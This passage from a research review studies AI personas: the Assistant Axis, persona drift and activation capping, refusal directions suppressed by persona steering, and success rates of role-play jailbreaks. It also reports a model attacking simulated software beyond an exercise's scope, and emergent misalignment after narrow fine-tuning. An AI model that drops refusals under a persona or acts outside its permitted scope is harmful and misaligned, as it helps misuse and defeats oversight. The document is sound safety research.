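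The default Assistant sits near one end of this first dimension. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. On the next nine dimensions it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end, so it is fairly ordinary on those.

The Assistant Axis measures the same contrast more directly. It runs from the average of the fully in-character role vectors to the default Assistant. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71. The paper recommends using the axis because the first component in some other model might not be about the Assistant.

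Steering along the axis changed how fully the models took on a role. Qwen, playing an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to adopt non-human identities, and Llama adopted human and non-human ones about equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

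### The same map in base models

To find out whether post-training created this map, Lu and colleagues ran answers written by Gemma's chat version through its base version and repeated the analysis. The first three components from the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it processes their words. The test did not cover text the base model generates itself, where it may not use the same dimensions to the same extent.

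Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from chat versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendlier and more helpful. The axis therefore already had a meaning before post-training, which seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human professions. This fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects among characters that the network can already play.

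### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tracked how the models' positions changed during conversations in which they had no assigned persona. Other language models played the user in 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested models stayed in or near the default range for up to 15 turns when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of three other models played the user.

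The user's latest message predicted a model's position well. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 messages into numerical summaries of their meaning, which explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the default. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away from it.

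The same summaries explained only 10% of the variance in how far the position changed from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues infer that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. They may be right, but this regression is a weak test because a change depends on the previous position as much as on the new one, and the latest message contains limited information about the previous position. Adding the previous position as a second predictor would test its effect more directly.

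This helps to explain why the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long conversations faded faster when users made practical requests, the kind that keep Lu and colleagues' models near the default. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal stock tips, far from the default. A series of requests for explanations brought it back into the default range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Distance from the original instruction may matter too. Li and colleagues (2024) attribute the loss of an assigned persona to models paying less attention to the instruction as a conversation gets longer.

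### Holding a model in its default range

A correlation between position and behaviour doesn't show that the drift causes bad answers. Lu and colleagues tested this by preventing the drift, with a method they call activation capping. For a direction v of length 1 and a threshold τ, they change the activations at a layer to

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 10 and the model is at 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds 4 units of v to bring the model up to 10. If the model is at 14, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Unlike ordinary steering, which is always applied, capping therefore acts only when the model moves too far from the Assistant.

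Lu and colleagues applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Because they chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on the same tests, the effect on new prompts could be somewhat smaller.

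They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen originally called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In the replay with capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. The user's messages stayed the same, so we don't know how a real person would have responded to the more careful answers, but the change in Qwen's replies is still good evidence that the model's position affected what it wrote.

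Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards one region of persona space "but only loosely tethers them to it". The drift supports this for the three models they tested. None was a frontier model, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments, so newer systems may drift either more or less from their default persona.

### A stable dimension without a stable position

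A model can represent a trait along the same internal direction in different contexts even if the level of the trait changes, just as a thermometer keeps the same scale when the temperature changes. For the level to stay fixed, the model's activations must also keep a stable position along that direction, at least if the direction captures the trait well.

The Assistant Axis is not evidence of a fixed level. It closely follows the dimension on which Lu and colleagues' roles differ most, and a model with no assigned role moves along it when a user becomes upset. Gilg and colleagues found the same pattern for task preferences. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports a comparable finding by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) that the direction representing whether a claim is true gives different readings under different personas.

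Even the stability of the dimensions is less certain than the role map suggests. Lu and colleagues calculated one set of components from all the roles together, so every role has a position on the same dimensions by construction. A stricter test would compare a sycophancy vector extracted while the model plays a pirate with one extracted while it plays a judge. Gilg and colleagues came close to this for preferences by fitting a separate probe for each persona. For most character traits, there is only the weaker evidence that one vector works in a range of situations.

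These methods are also badly suited to finding an invariant. If every character Qwen plays is slightly cautious, subtracting the average role vector removes that shared caution before the analysis begins. Principal component analysis then ranks the remaining dimensions by how much the roles differ on them, so an invariant would be in the discarded average or among the components with the least variation. Comparing the average role vectors of a model's base and post-trained versions might reveal a change that post-training made to every character. Lu and colleagues have the data to do this for Gemma. The two versions' vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99, but there could still be such a change. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by 14% of that length, and a small shift in the right direction may affect behaviour.

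Relative persistence is even harder to study this way, because each network has its own internal coordinates. A position of 5 in Qwen doesn't mean the same as a position of 5 in Llama. Researchers can compare how two models arrange the same roles, but they have to measure what each one writes to find out which is more cautious when playing a villain.

Zeng and colleagues' results seem at first to show that some traits persist. They extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and steered the models with them at increasing strengths. A trait counted as "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points at full strength. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Six traits of a good therapist, including empathy and trustworthiness, were also natural in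 both.

But a trait that starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5 points, however easy it is to steer. Zeng and colleagues also never subtracted the vectors, only added them, so they didn't test whether steering could make the models less resourceful or less empathetic. "Natural" therefore describes a strong default, which may or may not survive an opposing persona. Of 19 general traits, such as humour and optimism, steering could strengthen 16 in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss.

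### Whether personas have borders

So far, persona space looks continuous, and a model can stop anywhere in it. Beckmann and Butlin propose that it also contains distinct regions, each corresponding to a stable persona. A model must tend to settle into such a region and resist leaving it. Small movements within a region would be like changes of mood, while crossing into another would change the persona. Beckmann and Butlin want to know which part of an AI system, if any, would count as a mind, and a persona with clear borders would be a candidate.

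Beckmann and Butlin suggest three such regions: the default Assistant, a malicious persona that can appear after narrow harmful fine-tuning, and "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious being that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot. They distinguish these personas from roles, which they regard as shallower. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin region. They cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that playing historical roles convincingly left a model's internal representation of truth largely unchanged.

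If they are right, many tests of persistence have been easier to pass than they appear. An experimenter might find a trait in all 100 characters tested when the Assistant was playing every one, which would show that the trait persists across roles within a single persona. To rule this out, experimenters would need to measure the model's position as it plays each character. Lu and colleagues' map suggests that not all prompted roles are shallow, since some lie at the opposite end of the first component from the Assistant.

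There is little evidence for borders between personas. Lu and colleagues' models left the default gradually, and where they moved next was largely predictable from the latest message. Ordinary practical questions brought the model playing the illegal stock broker back to the Assistant. This looks more like a gradual pull towards the Assistant than a second region that is hard to leave. However, Beckmann and Butlin cite some evidence that the malicious persona is harder to leave. Ududec and colleagues (2026) had difficulty steering a model back once a conversation had brought it into that persona.

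Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin show how a persona might continue from one reply to the next. As a model processes text, it stores some of its internal results and reuses them later. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a persona called Aura. They left the words unchanged but shifted the stored results for Qwen's own earlier replies towards the Assistant persona. Asked "who are you?", Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model every time with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge's rating of how much Qwen resembled Aura from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The model's past state can therefore influence its present persona even when the text is identical, which would not be expected if the persona depended only on the messages.

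In the other experiment, they used capping to keep Qwen near the Assistant while it wrote, but not while it read the user's messages. Its position on the axis while reading was almost the same as without capping. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that, during the user's turn, the axis represents the user rather than the model's persona. If so, a persona isn't active throughout a conversation, and what a model's position represents depends on whose words it is processing.

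Both experiments concern one model and the Aura conversation, and neither tests for separate regions, because a persona could also carry over from reply to reply in a continuous space. A better test would bring a model to many different positions and then send it the same series of neutral messages from each one. It would be evidence for regions if the model's positions gathered in a few places and stayed there, and evidence against them if the positions all moved smoothly to the same place or stayed spread out.

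### What a single direction leaves out

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis both reduce a complicated property to a position on a line. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably too simple for the Assistant, some aspects of which may be represented non-linearly or exist only in the model's parameters. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) provides some evidence for a similar limitation. In three families of chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each added dimension, up to about ten, made it easier to recover information about a persona from the activations, so a single direction would have missed some of that information. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show how much the other dimensions affect behaviour.

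Vectors for different traits also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.751 between calm and dependable, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless. These overlaps may reflect stereotypes in the training text. Because of the overlap, steering a model to be calmer is likely to make it seem more dependable too, and a shift along the "calm" vector might actually be a change in dependability.

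The standard method can also fail to find a vector for a trait that the model does represent internally. The method needs examples of the trait, and gpt-oss refused to produce any for an evil character. Zeng and colleagues still managed to steer the original model using a vector from a fine-tuned copy.

The most direct evidence against a single Assistant direction comes from comparing languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Two independent extractions in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969. The similarity between English and the other languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with fewer web pages, and so probably less training text, generally had axes less like the English one.

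Noise explains little of the difference for Swahili. Two independent Swahili extractions had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Correcting for the noise in both languages raises the cosine between Swahili and English only to about

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Translation errors could still contribute, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and no human checked the translations. The model being studied also role-played less convincingly in languages with little web text, where it was fully in character in 38% of answers, compared with 82% in the best-represented languages. The overall pattern remained, however, when Yoo and colleagues included every answer. Most of the axes still seemed to represent something Assistant-like, since the words most associated with them included "recommendations" and "policies". The Assistant is meant to be the same character in every language, so if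 its direction changes this much, researchers can't assume that a direction found under one persona will be the same under another.

### The axis as a measure of safety

Drift can lead to harmful answers, so a developer might want to use the Assistant Axis as a warning signal. Lu and colleagues tested how well it predicts harm by having models answer a question in character and then respond to an unrelated dangerous request. The model's position during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which means it explained about 15 to 27% of the variance. Models very close to the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but the rate varied widely among those far from it.

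Much of this variation depends on which character the model plays. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how different a persona is from the default, but not whether the difference is good or bad. A useful monitor would need at least one more dimension, perhaps a persona vector for malice.

A reading can also change for reasons unrelated to the persona. *"Many Are My Names"* (2026), which uses a similar axis, warns that adding any direction with a high cosine similarity to the axis will move the model along it, whatever that direction represents. Differences between languages could also shift the reading. On the English axis, the default Assistant in each of the other 30 languages fell below the capping threshold calibrated in English. A cap at that threshold would therefore alter the model's ordinary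 answers in all 30 languages, even when its persona hadn't drifted.

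## Refusal under personas and jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. They especially want this trait to persist, because a model that refuses as the Assistant but complies as a villain will still help anyone who asks it to play the villain. Experimenters can also compare refusal across personas fairly easily, by sending a model the same harmful requests under each one and counting how many it declines.

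### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. By comparing each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, they found a single direction that seemed to govern refusal. Removing activity along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding activity made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

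With the refusal direction suppressed, Llama 2 7B gave the forbidden output in 79.9% of test cases when the prompt contained only the request, but in 22.6% when it also contained the developer's default instructions. Something besides this direction therefore affected whether the model complied, at least in Llama 2 7B. The instructions made little difference to Qwen 7B, which gave the forbidden output in 74.8% of cases without them and 79.2% with them.

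Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of requests in three chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Requests in some sets asked for help with crimes, while those in others left out necessary information or assumed the model had a human body. Each set produced its own refusal direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

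Strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. They declined more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how they declined, for instance by making a moral judgement or by pointing out that they weren't human. The main results are weak evidence that the directions are interchangeable, because the steering was so strong that Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests under every direction, leaving little room for any difference to show. Joad and colleagues provide better evidence by reporting the same trade-off under weaker steering.

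Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into thousands of simpler features. A small core of features was active in all kinds of refusal, and many others were active in only one or a few. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% on requests that the models declined for other reasons. Refusal therefore seems to have a common core and several more specialised parts. The study varied the requests but kept the default persona, so it doesn't show whether a persona changes any of these parts.

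### What a compliant persona does to refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested how a persona affects refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They extracted a persona vector for compliance, using the same subtraction other researchers used for sycophancy, and steered the models with it while they responded to 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The rate rose back to 96.8% when Zhong and Li then removed the persona component from the activations. Removing a random direction had no effect.

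| Condition | Llama refused | Llama incoherent | Qwen refused | Qwen incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.6% | 69.0% | 25.9% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 56.2% | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| Persona removed at the point of addition | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% | 26.5% |
| Persona removed slightly later | 85.9% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 11.5% |
| Random direction removed slightly later | 1.6% | 54.0% | 32.3% | 37.4% |

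The 96.8% figure is less informative than it looks because Zhong and Li removed the persona component at the same point in the network where they had added it, which mostly undoes the steering. In a fairer test, they removed it slightly later, after the network had further processed the altered activations. This restored Llama's refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%, so the persona component still mattered at that later point. Qwen showed the same pattern more weakly, partly because it refused only 69% of the requests to begin with.

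A drop in refusals also doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives harmful help. Of Llama's outputs that weren't refusals, 57% were incoherent. This suggests that the steering disrupted the model in general, and that disruption may also have stopped it from refusing. None of the 11 conditions in the main comparison adds a random direction of the same size, which would show how much disruption alone reduces refusal.

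Zhong and Li conclude that the model still works out that it should refuse, but the persona then keeps this from affecting the answer. Their evidence is that strengthening the refusal direction early in the network's processing didn't bring Llama's refusals back (2.6%), whereas strengthening it later partly did (42.8% or 65.5%, depending on the version).

Zhong and Li's experiment found that the network represents the compliant persona and refusal separately, so changing the persona can suppress refusal even though the two are distinct. This is more useful than the finding that a persona defined by compliance refuses less, which is unsurprising. The experiment covers only one artificial persona, which was added through steering. A persona assigned in a prompt, such as a villain or a pirate, may affect refusal through a different mechanism.

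### Why the two directions don't simply cancel out

One simple explanation would be that the compliance vector is just the refusal direction with its sign reversed. To check this, let r be the refusal direction and v the persona direction, both with a length of 1. Adding an amount a of v changes the model's position along r by

change along r = a × cos(v, r)

Zhong and Li measured cosines between the persona direction and the refusal direction r of −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, which correspond to angles of about 100 and 106 degrees. In Llama, each unit of persona therefore removes only 0.18 units of refusal, compared with a full unit if the directions were opposite (a cosine of −1). Most of the persona's effect on the activations is at right angles to r.

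The persona vector is therefore not a reversed refusal direction. But the small cosine makes cancellation inefficient, not impossible, because a strong enough push along v would still move the model some way along r. Early strengthening also failed to restore refusal, which is further evidence against cancellation. But if refusal has several directions, as Joad and colleagues found, the persona could be cancelling one that Zhong and Li didn't measure.

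Both directions are also almost perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with cosines between −0.118 and +0.127. In these two models, how far a persona is from the default has little relation to the refusal direction, so a character could be very unlike the Assistant and still refuse.

### Harmful answers under hostile and ordinary personas

Persona prompts change behaviour most when the characters are chosen because they are likely to comply. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of such personas and harmful questions from an existing dataset covering 44 categories of harm. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers, so its errors could account for much of the low baseline but not for an increase of this size.

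Steering the models back towards the Assistant made harmful answers less common, but it increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still answered, but with harmless advice. For example, when Llama played an extremist who opposed certain businesses, it suggested sabotage without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with steering. Part of a model's harmlessness therefore comes from what its character is inclined to recommend, which counting refusals does not measure. The result also fits the small cosine that Zhong and Li found between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis, although they measured it in smaller models.

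Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters five personas, each based on one of the Big Five personality traits. When they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, no model complied under any persona, so refusal didn't vary across these mild personas. However, the main test set had only 50 requests, and no compliance in 50 attempts is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 6%.

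Differences between personas appeared once Park and colleagues added a jailbreak. They prepared each attack against the model without a persona, then kept the attack text fixed and varied the persona. A conscientious persona raised one attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. The most protective persona lowered another attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. The same conscientious persona raised the success rates of the other two attacks by only 4 and 0 points, so it isn't unsafe in itself.

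Everyday roles can have similar effects. One attack succeeded 14% of the time against Llama 2 13B without a persona. Adding one of 15 role prompts that users had shared online changed that rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. A philosophy tutor prompt was at the upper end of this range and a performance engineer prompt was at the lower end, though neither has anything to do with safety.

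Park and colleagues also report that at least one persona raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. If personas had no effect, the no-persona condition would still have the highest success rate of the six conditions only about one time in six, so some persona would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations by chance. The count therefore doesn't show that personas generally weaken refusal. The size of the individual changes is much better evidence that personas matter.

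The wording of the personality prompts also affected how often attacks succeeded. For Llama 2 13B, average success rates across ten paraphrases of each prompt were 6 to 17 points higher than with the original wording. But the five traits stayed in the same order, with openness producing the most successful attacks and agreeableness the fewest.

### The order of the models

Park and colleagues also report one attack's success rate against every model under every persona, so their results can be used to test relative persistence. A lower rate means the model resisted more often.

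| Model | No persona | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
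| Mistral 7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Every model's resistance to the attack varies with the persona, though it varies little for Qwen, Vicuna and Mistral because the attack nearly always works on them. The models' ranking also changes. Llama 2 7B resists better than Llama 2 13B without a persona, but much worse with a conscientious one.

The two Llama 2 models resist best in all six columns, followed by the two Llama 3 models and then the other three. If a persona put the seven models in random order, this grouping would appear one time in 210. Only the large differences in resistance therefore persisted across these personas. The result covers one attack and no hostile characters, and a persona designed to comply might bring all seven models close to 100%.

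Park and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from Llama 2 13B's activations just before it answered, whether the attack would succeed. Across the six conditions, the average position along the probe's direction correlated with the success rate at 0.94. For the everyday roles, which weren't in the probe's training data, the correlation was 0.61. This suggests that ordinary personas shift the model along a direction related to refusal, but Park and colleagues didn't steer along that direction to test whether the shift changes the success rate.

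### Whether the model still recognises harm

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then decline. A persona could interfere with either step. If it interferes only with declining, recognition could persist across characters even though refusal doesn't.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested role-play jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and sent both with and without role-play. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play, depending on the model and test set, and from 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over four role-play prompts.

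They then measured how well the activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Let r be the average difference between the two without role-play, and δ the same difference with role-play. The share that remains is

retention = (δ · r) / |r|²

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated this value both in the text of the request and just before the model begins its answer.

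In the three models where role-play removed some refusals and left others intact, retention in the cases where refusal disappeared was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. The network still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but little of that distinction was left when it started to reply. In the cases where the model still refused, retention just before the answer had also fallen a long way, but only to 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the drop therefore comes with role-play in general, and only part with the loss of refusal.

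The high retention at the request may overstate recognition of harm. Activations there also reflect the words in the request, and harmful and harmless requests contain different words, so some of the difference would remain even in a network that made no judgement about harm. The role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen also left out a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, which could explain the pattern. That explanation is less likely because Gemma had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern (0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the answer).

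Role-play changed the models' activations just before the answer. Reversing some of these changes restored refusals, so these activations influence what the models do. However, one of the interventions also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. It seems to have made the models more likely to refuse requests in general, rather than restoring their ability to refuse those they recognised as harmful.

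The persona may not be the main cause of harmful compliance in role-play jailbreaks. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts of their role-play prompts in every combination, and adding the persona's description to the other parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points on average. The other parts had already caused much of the compliance, which left less room for an increase. Even so, a successful role-play jailbreak isn't clear evidence that the model has adopted a different character.

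Other researchers also found that models can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' review, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. Qin and colleagues (2026) observed models in role-play that acknowledged the safety risks in their written reasoning and complied anyway. These written acknowledgements are stronger evidence of recognition than a difference in activations.

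Recognition of harm is therefore more likely to persist than refusal, but it may be closer to knowledge than to character. A model playing a villain can know that a poison is dangerous, just as a model playing a pirate can know the capital of France, and the villain may value the poison because it is dangerous. A more complete test would have a model play many characters, each rating the same requests for harmfulness and then deciding whether to help, and would measure the ratings and decisions separately. If the ratings stayed within a narrow range while the decisions varied, that would show that recognition persists even under personas that don't care about harm.

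### What an attack success rate can show

Researchers usually summarise jailbreak tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced the forbidden output. The rate depends on the model, but also on the judge, the number of attempts the attacker is allowed and, as Park and colleagues' results show, the choice of attacks.

Zhong and Li scored the same outputs with several automated judges, and the results differed widely. One judge scores how harmful an answer is, while another classifies it as safe or unsafe, so they measure somewhat different things. For Llama under the compliant persona, the first judge gave a success rate of 7.0%, and the second rated 41.9% of the outputs unsafe. When the persona was combined with an early boost to the refusal direction, the figures were 0.8% and 98.1%. A reader who saw only one of the last two figures could conclude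 that the model was almost completely safe or almost completely unsafe.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Attackers can make far more. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes how a chatbot declined a request about a biological weapon but eventually complied after experts at the UK's AI Security Institute sent it thousands of automated prompts.

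A low attack success rate can't show that refusal is invariant. Even if n random attempts all fail, the true success probability could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and the next attacker may use a different method. One successful attack refutes the claim that a model always refuses, provided that the attack is repeatable and someone has checked the output. A success that hasn't been repeated could be the judge's mistake.

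Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes tests of 22 models in which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model proved vulnerable, so the low overall rate did not mean that any of them always refused.

A jailbreak can succeed while the model is still playing the Assistant, so only a failure to refuse under an assigned persona shows that refusal doesn't carry over to that persona. Lu and colleagues found such failures, at rates far higher than the judge's errors could explain.

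A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage a jailbreak could do. Two models could have the same rate even if one mostly gives help that a web search would also provide and the other mostly gives dangerous help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use.

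### Refusals by the model and blocks by filters

Users of a commercial chatbot seldom interact with the model alone. Developers can add separate classifiers that check the conversation and flag or block dangerous content. If a classifier blocks answers about weapons whichever persona the model adopts, the system will seem to refuse every time, even if the model always complied.

This makes results for open-weight and commercial systems hard to compare. Zhong and Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all tested models directly, so their figures describe the models' own behaviour. A test through a commercial product usually measures the model and its filters together. To find out whether the model's refusal persists, an experimenter needs to switch the filters off or record whether the model or a filter stopped each answer.

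The AI Security Institute switched off the filters when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, although it wasn't testing refusal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated software outside the scope of a security exercise. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's usual safeguards are designed to block this activity, so a test with them on could have missed it.

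The increase doesn't necessarily mean newer models are less restrained. Completing an attack also takes skill, so an older model might have tried and failed. Astra may also have noticed that its environment was simulated. But the test shows why the distinction matters, since a developer can improve a product's safeguards while the model's own behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

### Whether frontier models have become more robust

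The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best-protected models required longer and more sophisticated attacks for certain kinds of harmful request. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

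More recent results show large differences between developers. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a July press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models on requests about weapons and cyber attacks. For each model, FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

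| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Despite their zeros, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 may still have complied with some requests, because an attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have counted as a success. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks are also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, even for attacks assembled from the same techniques. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

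Determined experts can still bypass models' safeguards. The Indian Express reports that the AI Security Institute's team recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, and that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The article doesn't name the ChatGPT version, so this result doesn't directly contradict FAR.AI's.

None of these figures measures the model without its filters, so the rise in robustness isn't evidence that refusal has become a more stable trait. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team attributes the gains to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. That investment includes separate classifiers and additional training.

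Another result from the same talk is a reason to doubt that the gains reflect a general disposition. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards for a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the reported improvement between generations. A general reluctance to cause harm should make the model resist in both cases, so the gap suggests that its developer mainly strengthened the defences around particular topics.

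## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can change the Assistant itself, whereas a jailbreak leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next conversation starts with the ordinary Assistant again. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The amount of training needed to cause this, and to reverse it, is a measure of how stable the model's default character is.

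### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the Assistant's code contained security flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told some users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for humanity's eradication.

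A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates for GPT-4o of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate for the later GPT-4.1 was about 50%, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). The effect also appeared in the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

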